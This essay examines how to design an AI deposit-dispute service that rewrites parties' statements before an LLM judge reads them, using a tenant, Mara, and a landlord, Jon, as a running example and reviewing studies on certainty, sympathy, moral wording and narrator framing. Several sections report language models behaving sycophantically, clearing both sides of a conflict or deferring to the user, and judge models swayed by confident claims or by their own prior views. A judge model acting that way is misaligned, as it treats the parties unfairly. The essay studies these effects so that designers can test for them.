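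The two studies also differ on a common technical fix, setting the temperature to zero so that the model always chooses the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at this setting, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased the distortion of certainty. The designer therefore has to test it with the rewriter being used.

Suppose Jon writes "The tenant may have burned the carpet", and the rewriter produces "The landlord states that the tenant burned the carpet." The stronger accusation may help Jon. But if Mara proves that the burn was there before she moved in, Jon appears to have made a false accusation when he had only raised a possibility. Mara's own "absolutely spotless" can hardly become more certain, so the drift toward certainty brings a cautious party closer to a bold one by attributing claims to the cautious party that they didn't make.

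The simplest protection is to copy exactly the words each party uses to show how certain they are ("may", "probably", "as far as I know") while rewriting the rest of the sentence. Software can then check that each of these words or phrases is still attached to the same claim. To catch changes in certainty that don't involve such words, the service can show a separate model both versions, in both orders, and ask which sounds more certain, as Belem and colleagues did.

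### What to do with Mara's certainty

A designer has at least four ways to handle Mara's first sentence, "I left the flat absolutely spotless", and her third, "A friend who works in lettings says I am certain to win."

| Choice | First sentence | Third sentence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the certainty | The tenant states that the flat was completely clean when she left it. | The tenant states that a friend who works in lettings says she is certain to win. | A bold party keeps an advantage it may not deserve. |
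| Remove it | Was the flat clean when the tenant left it? | Is the tenant likely to win? | The judge model loses the party's own account. |
| Attribute it | The tenant says she is certain that the flat was completely clean. | The tenant says that her friend is certain that she will win. | The rewrite draws attention to the certainty. |
| Ask for its basis | Were you in every room on the last day? | Has your friend seen the flat? | The service needs another round of questions. |

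Certainty is hard to remove from the first sentence because no word in it expresses certainty. "Absolutely" describes how clean the flat was, not how sure Mara is. The rewriter could add doubt ("The tenant believes that the flat was clean"), but Mara expressed none. It could also turn the sentence into a question, but that would lose her account. The third sentence can become a question with almost no loss, because the judge model already has to answer that question.

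Keeping the certainty is most defensible when the speaker was there and can be held to what they said. Mara was in the flat on her last day. If Jon produces a dated photograph of a filthy oven, she was wrong about something she was in a position to know, which is a reason for the judge model to give her other claims less weight. Softening her claim would spare her that consequence, so removing certainty can protect a party who exaggerates. The friend may never have seen the flat, and loses nothing if the prediction is wrong.

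Attribution makes sense for the third sentence, where the certainty is someone else's and the judge model needs to be told whose. It does little good for the first sentence and may do harm, because Mara never wrote that she was certain, and explicit statements of conviction produced more sycophancy than plain statements did in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues.

Asking a party for the basis of its claim separates what it saw from what it concluded. If Mara answers that she cleaned every room herself that morning, her claim is an eyewitness account. If Jon says he thinks she burned the carpet because nobody else lived there, he is drawing an inference, and the judge model can treat it as one. But an open request for reasons also invites persuasive explanations, and JUPE found that plausible explanations made most judge models more likely to accept wrong answers. Short factual questions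 leave less room for such explanations and give less advantage to the party who explains things better.

A designer who leaves a party's expressed certainty in the statement can also change the judge model's instructions. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to let the user's premise influence them was unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more susceptible on debate questions, and it worked least well against the most certain users. Ten worked examples were more effective. They took the model through a series of steps, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with the most certain users, they reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score for being swayed from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1 means the model chooses an option ten times as often when the user favours it.

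For Mara's case, the equivalent step would be to ask what the judge model would decide if she had hedged and Jon had been certain. The worked examples made Claude Haiku 4.5 lean further against whatever the user suggested, and Gemma 3 remained noticeably susceptible to the most certain users. Bhalla and Gligorić also checked that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence after the change. A dispute service can run the same check on its own judge model with the signed check-out report.

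## Emotional content

Emotion, like certainty, can come from a statement's wording or from what it claims. Mara's fourth sentence is "My daughter was in hospital that month, so I missed the inspection and was sick with worry about the money." It contains emotive wording, a reported feeling and a fact that moves the reader, and a neutral rewrite affects each differently.

| Material | In Mara's sentence | What a neutral rewrite does |
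|---|---|---|
| Emotive wording | "sick with worry" | Replaces it with plain words |
| Reported feeling | She was extremely worried about the money | Keeps it, unless the rewriter has to preserve only factual claims |
| Moving fact | Her daughter was in hospital | Keeps it |

The wording is hard to separate from the feeling because it also conveys how strong the feeling was. "The tenant was worried" would be too weak, so the rewrite uses "extremely worried". If Mara meant that worry had made her physically ill, even "extremely worried" leaves out a fact.

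The hospital stay invites pity, but it also explains why Mara missed the inspection. A rewriter could try to remove the appeal to pity and keep the explanation by writing "The tenant missed the inspection for family medical reasons." That is vaguer than what Mara wrote, so Jon would find it harder to challenge, and the judge model would no longer have the information to distinguish a child's hospital stay from a dental appointment.

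### What toning down changes

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) tested a system that rewrites news to make it less upsetting. A small classifier estimated how much of each text's emotion was anger, fear, sadness, joy, love or surprise. The text's "stimulus score" was the sum of anger, fear and surprise, capped at 1. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrote 800 news items in two modes, with instructions to reduce emotional intensity and preserve all facts, names and numbers. One mode produced a single neutral sentence, and the other added a sentence of background to help the reader take the news calmly.

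The average score fell from 0.482 to 0.419 in the neutral mode (13.1%) and to 0.389 with the added background (19.3%). In the neutral mode, scores fell by 18% to 21% for sport, business and technology, but stayed almost the same for world news (0.659 to 0.660). According to Inoshita, words like "explosion" and "attack" in reports of wars and terrorism state what happened, so the rewriter has to keep them. Across all the items, anger fell from 0.34 to 0.24, while fear barely changed. Neutral rewriting would therefore probably change Mara's angry sentence about theft more than the one about her daughter.

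Inoshita checked in two ways whether the neutral rewrites kept the original meaning. The similarity score between the original and the rewrite averaged 0.846, where 1 would be a perfect match. A second model classified the original as implying the rewrite in 95.1% of cases and contradicting it in 1.9%. Because the second check runs in only one direction, it can miss omissions that matter in a dispute. "The tenant missed the inspection" follows from Mara's sentence, so a rewrite that left out her daughter would pass. A dispute service should also check whether the rewrite implies the original.

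The mode with added background is unsuitable for disputes because it introduces new claims, and only 27.8% of its rewrites followed from the original text. The neutral mode's sentences scored about a quarter lower on a standard measure of readability, which is a problem because a party has to be able to read a rewrite to correct it. The emotion scores came from a classifier, so they don't show that readers felt calmer or that a judge model would have decided differently.

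### Sympathy on appeal

The best-known test of whether a model responds to a sympathetic party began as an experiment on people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. They gave the defendant legally irrelevant personal characteristics that made him either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and included a weak precedent that either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Each judge read one of the four combinations.

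Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. It had no detectable effect, whereas the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only about eight judges per combination. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law, and sympathy made little difference to their decisions.

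Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, which, like the students, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Mousicos (2025), in *Study*, a news report on the experiment, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by a language model and edited by the two researchers, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

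GPT-4o is an old model, but a follow-up by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), suggests the same about GPT-5. They gave the model and 61 federal judges a case about a passenger hurt in a friend's car, in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*, the experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a strict rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. If GPT-5 was always right, sympathy can't have changed any of its answers.

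### Does such a judge model need a rewriter?

The sympathetic version of the war-crimes case differed in facts about the defendant, which a neutral rewrite would have kept. The result is therefore weak evidence about emotive wording, and no evidence about the formatting and confident claims that also sway judge models. Even if every judge model behaved like this, and emotionally moving facts were harmless, a rewriter might still be useful.

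Models are also less detached in other settings. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* had 20 models play jurors with set backgrounds and politics and decide criminal cases with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statements made five models more lenient on average and 15 harsher. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, Gemini 3 Flash moved 0.55 points towards leniency and Qwen3 0.59 points towards severity. GPT-5.5 became only 0.11 points harsher on average, but it changed its verdict about 18% of the time, in both directions. Some of those changes may be noise.

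The statements also contained explanations and admissions, so a practising lawyer rated each one's emotional force and remorse to isolate the effect of emotion. More emotional statements reduced severity in a modest majority of models but increased it in some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Pity was also the least reliable technique on the maths graders that Hwang and colleagues tested. It is hard to predict whether an emotional plea to an unfamiliar judge model will help or hurt the party who makes it, and a rewriter that tones the plea down sometimes helps that party.

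Facts alone can also change how a model rates a person's character. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to rate the trustworthiness and moral character of Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. Lucia behaves identically in two versions of the story, but the classmate returns the iPad in one and breaks it in the other. All five models rated Lucia higher when the iPad was broken, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, against a human benchmark of 0.5. The story used no emotive wording, so a neutral rewrite would not have removed the effect.

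Liu's study was small, and the iPad test measured ratings of character, not decisions. The iPad test also concerned someone harmed by another person, unlike a mother whose child falls ill. A dispute service might more readily believe a party who comes across as a victim, even about unrelated matters. For example, a judge model that rates Mara's character more highly because Jon kept her money might also be too quick to accept her account of the carpet.

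### Whether ignoring sympathy is a fault

Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better or worse judge, but they lean towards worse. Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* quotes Posner and Saran's argument that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, so the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. Posner and Saran also reason that GPT-4o decided like a student, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. Posner raised the same point in a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

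The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring how a lawyer portrays a defendant. Judges rarely defend deciding by sympathy. Sonia Sotomayor said at her confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court that "it is not the heart that compels conclusions in cases" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. In one of its experiments, however, judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt when the debtor had spent the money on a sick relative rather than a holiday.

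Whether a judge departs from a rule openly also matters. The judges in the war-crimes experiment gave written reasons that discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, and a party can't answer a reason that the judge doesn't state. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a more open approach in her article with Rapoport. When the law compels a result she dislikes, she follows it, says so in a footnote, and may urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers beforehand that they might prefer to settle.

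A judge model's written reasons are a poor test of what affects its decisions, because a model, like a human judge, may be influenced by something its reasons omit. A designer who wants to know whether the hospital stay changes the decision has to run the case with and without it.

The argument for sympathy is also weaker in Mara's dispute than in a criminal appeal. The state mainly bears the loss when a court is lenient towards a defendant, but anything extra that Mara receives out of pity comes from Jon. He may have a sick child too, and not have thought it right to mention. A judge model that gave Mara £100 for her bad month would be rewarding her for telling it about her troubles.

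A judge model is wrong to ignore an emotionally moving fact when the rules make it relevant. Suppose the deposit service allows a late objection if the tenant had a good reason for missing the inspection. A model that dismissed the tenant's hospital stay as an appeal to sympathy would be misapplying that rule.

### When feeling is what the parties dispute

In some disputes, the decision depends on what somebody felt. Under England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, harassing a person includes alarming them or causing them distress, and a court can award damages for the anxiety the harassment caused. In English discrimination cases, tribunals award compensation for injury to feelings, using three bands of seriousness that the Court of Appeal set out in *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002). A claimant's account of how distressed she was therefore helps determine how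 much she receives.

A rewriter designed for deposit disputes would understate severe emotional effects. For example, it might change "I was too frightened to open my own front door" to "The claimant reports feeling afraid". The rewriter should keep the degree of the feeling and everything the person did because of it, such as not opening the door, missing work or seeing a doctor. Those consequences are also easier to check than the feeling.

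Tone can also be evidence. Suppose Jon had sent Mara twenty abusive messages in one night, and she complained of harassment. A rewrite of her exhibits that read "The landlord contacted the tenant repeatedly about the deposit" would leave out the abuse. The rewriter should restate what the parties say to the service and keep the messages they sent each other word for word.

In disputes over the care of a child, the Children Act 1989 requires English courts to consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of the child's age and understanding. Rewriting "I don't like it at Dad's because it's boring and he shouts" in neutral adult prose would keep the wish but remove the wording that helps a reader judge how well the child understands the choice.

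Feeling is also useful to a mediator, who helps the parties reach their own agreement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played a seller arguing over a basketball shirt with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and the rest had none. The instructions for both kinds of mediator listed hostile language as a reason to step in. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator intervened. It did not fall significantly in the other two groups.

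Calmer sellers did not clearly lead to more agreements. Across the groups, 47% to 58% of disputes ended with someone walking away, and the differences could be due to chance. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear. Still, a mediator who reads only neutral rewrites can't see that a conversation is getting heated. A service that tries to settle disputes before deciding them could show the original messages to the mediator and the rewrites only to the judge model.

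### Walton's test for appeals to pity

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the appeal to pity as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued, most fully in *Appeal to Pity* (1997), that it is sometimes a good argument. He judged an appeal by the kind of conversation in which it occurs, what that conversation is meant to settle, and whether the pitiable fact bears on that. When a charity asks for money, people's suffering is the reason to give. A student's difficult year is irrelevant to whether a proof in an exam is correct, but relevant to whether the student should be allowed to retake the exam.

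A relevant story may still be false, and its relevance doesn't show how much it should count. Walton also wrote about the testimony of Nayirah, a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti girl who told a group of members of the US Congress in 1990 that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of hospital incubators and left them to die. Her story was relevant to whether the United States should go to war. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, and later investigations did not substantiate the story. Pity can make people less inclined to question a weak claim, even when the claim is relevant.

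The main objection to the test is that whoever chooses the question largely decides which appeals pass. Her daughter's illness is irrelevant to what the burn in Mara's carpet cost, but it may count if the question is what would be fair between Mara and Jon. Mara will want the broad question and Jon the narrow one. The argument about sympathy then takes place when the question is chosen, and the test's designer may settle it without noticing.

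In a dispute service, the tenancy agreement and the service's rules can fix the questions before either party writes anything, so a moving story can't shape them. When the rule writers choose a broad standard, such as "reasonable" or "fair in the circumstances", they make more of the parties' lives relevant. A moving story can still shape the questions if the judge model writes them after reading the statements. A service should therefore publish its questions and let parties argue that a question is too narrow.

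The hospital stay is harder to sort than the exam because it is relevant to one question in Mara's case but not to another. A designer can therefore apply the test to each question separately. One run of the judge model reads the fourth sentence and decides whether Mara had a good reason to miss the inspection. Another run decides what the burn cost without reading that sentence. Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia experiments suggest that leaving the sentence out works better than telling the model to ignore it.

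The designer can check whether pity is affecting either decision by changing Mara's reason to one such as jury service, which is a good excuse but evokes little pity.

| Why Mara missed the inspection | Did she have a good reason? | What did the burn cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter was in hospital | Yes | Same amount |
| She was on jury service | Yes | Same amount |
| She forgot | No | Same amount |

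If the judge model excuses the hospital stay but not the jury service, it may be responding to pity, or it may be treating illness as a better excuse. The comparison is fair only if the service's rules treat the two alike. If the model excuses Mara even when she forgot, its decision doesn't depend on her reason. For the cost of the burn, the designer should deliberately include the sentence about the daughter being in hospital, to test whether the separate runs are needed. They are needed if the model sets a lower cost when the sentence is included.

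Splitting the case by question can also remove a fact that one party needs. Jon might argue that a mother who spent most of her last month at a hospital bedside is unlikely to have left the flat spotless. Mara's most sympathetic fact would then be evidence against her, and deciding how clean the flat was without that fact would be unfair to Jon. The service should therefore show both parties which facts each run will include and let either of them ask to add one.

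## Moral appeals and who tells the story

Mara's fifth sentence, "Keeping a family's deposit is simply theft, and no decent person would do it", is harder to rewrite than the one about her daughter. A rewriter can replace "sick with worry" with plainer words for the same feeling, but there is no plainer word for "theft". It both describes what Jon did and condemns it. Words like "betrayal", "neglect" and "cheating" also combine description with condemnation.

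Philosophers call words like "betrayal," which both describe and condemn an act, thick terms, and they disagree about whether the description can be separated from the condemnation. If it can, a rewriter can report the description as a claim and attribute the condemnation to the speaker. Some philosophers think it can't, because nobody could tell which acts count as betrayals without some grasp of why betrayal is wrong. If they are right, every neutral substitute changes the claim.

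### Three ways to rewrite "theft"

The shortest neutral version of Mara's sentence is "The landlord has kept the deposit," which nobody disputes. In English law, theft requires dishonesty, and someone who honestly believes he has a legal right to the money is not dishonest. So if Mara means "theft" literally, she is claiming that Jon had no right to the deposit and knew it. If she thinks Jon invented the damage, that claim is central to her case, and the neutral version leaves it out.

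The rewriter can instead keep the word and attribute it to Mara, but then the judge model receives her verdict along with her claim. The word would also apply to a landlord who made an honest deduction for a burnt carpet.

A third option is to state what would have to be true for the word to fit and present that as a claim for the judge model to assess.

| Treatment | Rewrite | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
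| Replace the word | The landlord has kept the deposit. | Mara loses her accusation. |
| Keep the word | In the tenant's view, keeping a family's deposit is theft, and no decent person would do it. | The judge model receives her verdict on Jon. |
| State the claim | The tenant claims that the landlord had no right to keep the deposit and knew it. She considers this morally wrong. | The rewriter has to guess what she meant. |

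If the guess is wrong and Mara was only angry, the third version attributes to her a serious accusation she never meant to make. The service can ask her, "Are you saying that Jon knew he had no right to the money?" If she says no, the rewriter drops the accusation, and if she says yes, the service can ask for evidence.

The remark about decent people contains nothing the judge model can check, so the third version presents it only as a moral opinion. The judge model needs that opinion only if the service's rules depend on what a decent landlord would do.

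The same method works for other thick terms. Suppose Jon promised to overlook small marks and then charged for them, and Mara calls this a betrayal. "The landlord charged for small marks" leaves out the promise, which might change the result. The rewriter should state what trust the word refers to.

A neutral rewrite has to keep some evaluative words, because the rules for deciding a dispute contain them. Deposit disputes, for example, often depend on whether damage goes beyond "fair wear and tear". If Jon writes that the burn goes beyond fair wear and tear, the judge model has to decide whether he is right.

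### The story in the third person

A neutral rewrite also changes who tells the story. Mara writes "I left the flat" and the rewriter writes "The tenant states that she left the flat". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures the effect of such changes using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash made eleven edited versions of each post, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged them. Each of these four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

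A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's usual verdict on the unedited post.

| Edit | What it does | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (three edits) | Removes a minor sentence, changes a trivial detail or adds an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Persuasion (six edits) | Adds a sentence that makes the narrator or the other party look worse | 10.8% |
| Point of view, first person | Removes the forum's language and asks "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
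| Point of view, third person | Retells the events neutrally about "the main person" | 27.3% |

The two point-of-view edits had an average flip rate of 24.3%, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. The models' noise floors, measured on unedited posts, ranged from 4% to 13%, so the surface edits did little or nothing beyond chance. Of the dilemmas, 37.9% did not flip under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

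Of the eleven edits, the third-person version changed the most verdicts. The model was told to write it in "clear and neutral language" without changing activities, settings or relationships. A designer might give a neutral rewriter nearly the same instructions.

Some of that effect probably comes from a change in the question. For the original posts, the models decided whether the narrator was "the asshole". For the edited versions, they decided who was at fault or in the wrong, which is a different standard. The first-person edit kept the narrator's "I" and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, only six points fewer than the third-person edit. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. So the switch to third person may have much less effect than 27.3% suggests. A designer testing a rewriter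 should keep the judge model's questions and answer options fixed.

The flips also don't show whether the third-person verdicts were better or worse. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change who seems responsible and how deliberate an act appears.

The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested are no longer current, so a designer should repeat the comparison on the judge model in use. The rewriter can also keep the first person, since "I cleaned the whole flat before I left", under the heading "Tenant's statement", is plain and uniform too. The designer can run the judge on the original statements, a first-person rewrite and a third-person rewrite, and have people examine the disputes where the decisions differ.

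### Which way the verdicts moved

With the point-of-view edits, the models blamed a single party less often, and more often blamed everyone or no one. If the same happened in deposit disputes, a neutral rewrite might lead to more split awards, even where one party was plainly right. Of the flips that moved blame onto or off the narrator, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 in the narrator's favour. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable, with more than half flipping across the eleven edits. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped about 9% of the time.

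When narrators reported that other people thought they were wrong, the share of verdicts against them rose by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift among the persuasive sentences. Statements such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" were meant to help the narrator, but they raised that share by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models judged no one at fault. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four judged him at fault.

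Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. The narrators may also have lost credit for remorse, because Gemini was instructed to remove any doubt or regret that contradicted the new sentence. In one post, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Either way, a neutral rewrite that says "The tenant states that she did nothing wrong" keeps the claim that may count against her.

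### Siding with the narrator

A model's verdict may also depend on which party is telling the story. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that uses posts from the same Reddit forum to test whether models protect a user's self-image when criticism is due. In the first version, eight models excused the narrator in 42% of the cases where the forum had found the narrator at fault.

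A later version of ELEPHANT tests models on both sides of a conflict. A model retells 1,591 posts, whose narrators the forum had judged not in the wrong, from the other party's perspective. The model under test reads the two versions separately and can answer only that the narrator is or is not in the wrong. Eleven models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of these pairs with newer models. They tested each model through both its API, the interface that software developers use, and its consumer app.

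| Model | Cleared both parties, API | Cleared both parties, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

A dispute service would normally use the API, where three of the four models did much better than the earlier average. Klem and Peters could not identify why the API and app results differed, but apps add their own instructions, and a dispute service will too.

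Prompt instructions can worsen a model's judgement more than they improve it. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini cleared both parties in 24.6% of the 1,591 pairs. Telling it to put accuracy and independent judgement above agreement lowered the figure only to 19.4%, while telling it to prioritise agreement and validation raised it to 62.7%. A line in a judge model's prompt about making each party feel supported could therefore lead it to clear both parties more often.

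The benchmark probably overstates the problem, because the two versions of a conflict do not always contain the same facts. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she goes out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model that clears both narrators may be responding to different descriptions. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a 2026 student project by Wang, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. The measured rate fell by 13 percentage points when Wang used only the faithful pairs. The model that retold the posts made mistakes that a neutral rewriter can also make.

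The answer format also affects the result, because someone who thinks neither the teenager nor the mother did anything very wrong would answer "not in the wrong" twice, and the benchmark would count this as siding with the narrator.

In a deposit dispute, the judge model reads Mara's and Jon's statements together and can't award both of them the full £1,200. The risk that it favours the narrator is greatest when one party writes little or nothing, and it also grows if the service asks for general advice instead of a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models only the posts, with no instruction to judge, verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict.

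Models readily defer to their own user, so a judge model's prompt should describe Mara and Jon as parties to a case and present neither as the user.

### What the judge model already agrees with

A judge model can favour a claim because of what the claim says, however plainly a party states it. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims, which were matters of opinion, misinformation, or harmful claims such as negative stereotypes. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive the arguments were, and compared the ratings of arguments that supported opposite positions in the same way.

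One model rated the persuasiveness of "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7. Each claim was a single sentence with no evidence, and people rated both 1. All 15 models showed this kind of bias, and the average gap between matched claims reached 3.4 points. An unsupported claim that matched a model's position could score higher than a well-made argument for the other side.

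Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the models to set agreement aside made it worse in 35% to 43% of the conditions. They also read the models' reasoning for giving bare assertions high scores. In 88% of these cases, the model identified the lack of evidence but scored the claim highly anyway, often because it was widely accepted.

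The models may have been right to give more credit to the claim that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, since it is true. To test whether truth explained the ratings, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr Soriel Anvik and trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him. The model's rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. These were among the largest changes, and the average was a little over one point. Training on critical documents produced the opposite pattern. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the model's ratings can't have reflected the truth about him.

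In the experiment closest to a dispute, two speakers debated a claim in speeches with the same structure, and models scored them. On harmful claims, OLMo 3 7B gave the speaker on the true side a score 0.36 points higher, and Gemma 2 9B gave that speaker a score 2.22 points higher. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning raised its gap to 2.86 points.

Prior knowledge often helps a judge model. If Jon claims that a ten-year-old carpet was as good as new, the model should doubt him. But agreeing that landlords treat families badly doesn't help it judge whether Mara's carpet was burnt when she moved in. The effect on a current judge model may be much smaller than in the study, because most of the models studied were small and the reported gaps come from claims far more extreme than anything in a deposit dispute.

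Still, a model's prior views could interfere with how it applies the service's rules. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model's scores become unreliable when the answer key it is given contradicts what it learned in training. For example, if a tenant who misses the inspection without good reason can't dispute its findings, a judge model whose prior views conflict with that rule might not apply it consistently. A designer can check by running the same dispute under a strict and a lenient version of the rule and seeing whether the decisions follow each version.

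Choosing a judge model that rarely flatters its users won't necessarily solve this problem, so a designer has to test for both biases. The two seem to develop differently in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Most of it was already there before preference training, the stage at which a model learns from examples of which answers people prefer. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. In Tülu 3, one of the same families, Zahraei and colleagues found that preference training widened the gap between matched misinformation claims from 2.44 to 3.29 points.

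### Values that look neutral to the rewriter

The claims about bleach had no emotive words, formatting or padding, so a neutral rewriter would have found nothing to remove. The same is likely true of a party's moral claim that the judge model agrees with. The claim persuades because the model agrees with it, and that agreement survives any rewrite that keeps the claim.

The rewriter may also fail to classify a claim as moral. Suppose Mara writes "Landlords should not profit from families in difficulty" and Jon writes "Owners should be free to set whatever terms they like." Both are moral claims that favour the person making them. A rewriter trained to treat the first as common sense might leave it as a plain statement but begin the second with "In the landlord's view". The judge model would then treat Mara's value as background and Jon's as opinion. A designer who shares Mara's value could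 miss the difference.

This is a prediction from the studies above, but it is easy to test. The designer can write several dozen pairs of moral claims that favour opposite parties, run them through the rewriter, and count how often it attributes or softens each party's claims. It should treat both parties alike. The pairs should include claims the designer finds obvious, because a rewriter is most likely to let those through.

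Using a rewriter from a different company may not help, because different companies' models can share the same values. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, all 15 models leaned the same way on harmful claims and misinformation. A fixed rule is safer. For example, the rewriter could attribute every sentence about what people should do, or what is fair or decent, to the party who wrote it, however obvious the sentence seems. This rule treats the parties alike, but it can't stop the judge model from agreeing with a party's moral claims.

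To find out whether that agreement affects decisions, the designer can run the same dispute with Mara's moral claim, with Jon's, with both and with neither. If neither claim is relevant under the service's rules, the decision should stay the same apart from noise. If Mara's claim changes the decision and Jon's doesn't, the judge model probably favors Mara's moral view. The service can leave moral claims out of the runs that determine what happened to the carpet, and include them only where a rule depends on what is fair.

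The Anvik experiment also suggests a risk for a service that trains its own judge model. Training on a tenants' charity's advice or a landlord association's newsletters could teach the model to find one side more persuasive, even if none of the documents mentions a deposit. The designer should repeat the four-version test after any such training.

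## What an honest party loses

Ana, the tenant who left her flat undamaged but whose phone died before she could photograph the bedroom, has nothing to hide. Suppose her landlord accuses her of burning the bedroom carpet, and she writes:

> There was no burn. I spent an hour on my hands and knees on that carpet on the last morning, looking for an earring. I'm almost sure I cleaned the fridge, but I was tired by then. Everything else was clean.

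A rewriter returns four sentences of similar length, in which the tenant states that the bedroom carpet had no burn, that she spent an hour of the last morning searching it for an earring, that she is almost sure she cleaned the fridge although she was tired, and that the rest of the flat was clean.

Nearly every claim survived. The rewriter cut "on my hands and knees" as colour, though it meant Ana's eyes were a foot from the carpet. But a reader could also infer things from the original that Ana never claimed. The carpet comes first and takes up more than half of the statement, so it is probably the point she cares about. She hesitates over the fridge and is blunt about the burn, which suggests that she doesn't state everything with the same confidence. The earring explains how she knows. She never wrote "because", but a reader supplies it from the order of the sentences, and a rule that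 sorts claims by date or topic could separate those sentences.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) conclude in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because the speaker's choice between them may depend on something the listener doesn't know. They had people pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then asked them for either the half-full or the half-empty cup. People who heard "half-empty" tended to choose the cup that had started full. Speakers tend to say "half empty" of a cup that has lost some water, so the phrase hints at the cup's past.

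In a deposit dispute, "two of the six blinds were broken" and "four of the six blinds worked" are such a pair. A landlord who writes the first may be remembering when all six worked. A rewriter that always counts the broken blinds would hint at this to the judge model even when the party never meant it. A rewriter that follows the party's wording would let a skilful party choose the more useful hint. Giving both numbers avoids the problem, and the service can then ask how many blinds worked when the tenant moved in. The answer is an explicit claim that the other side can dispute.

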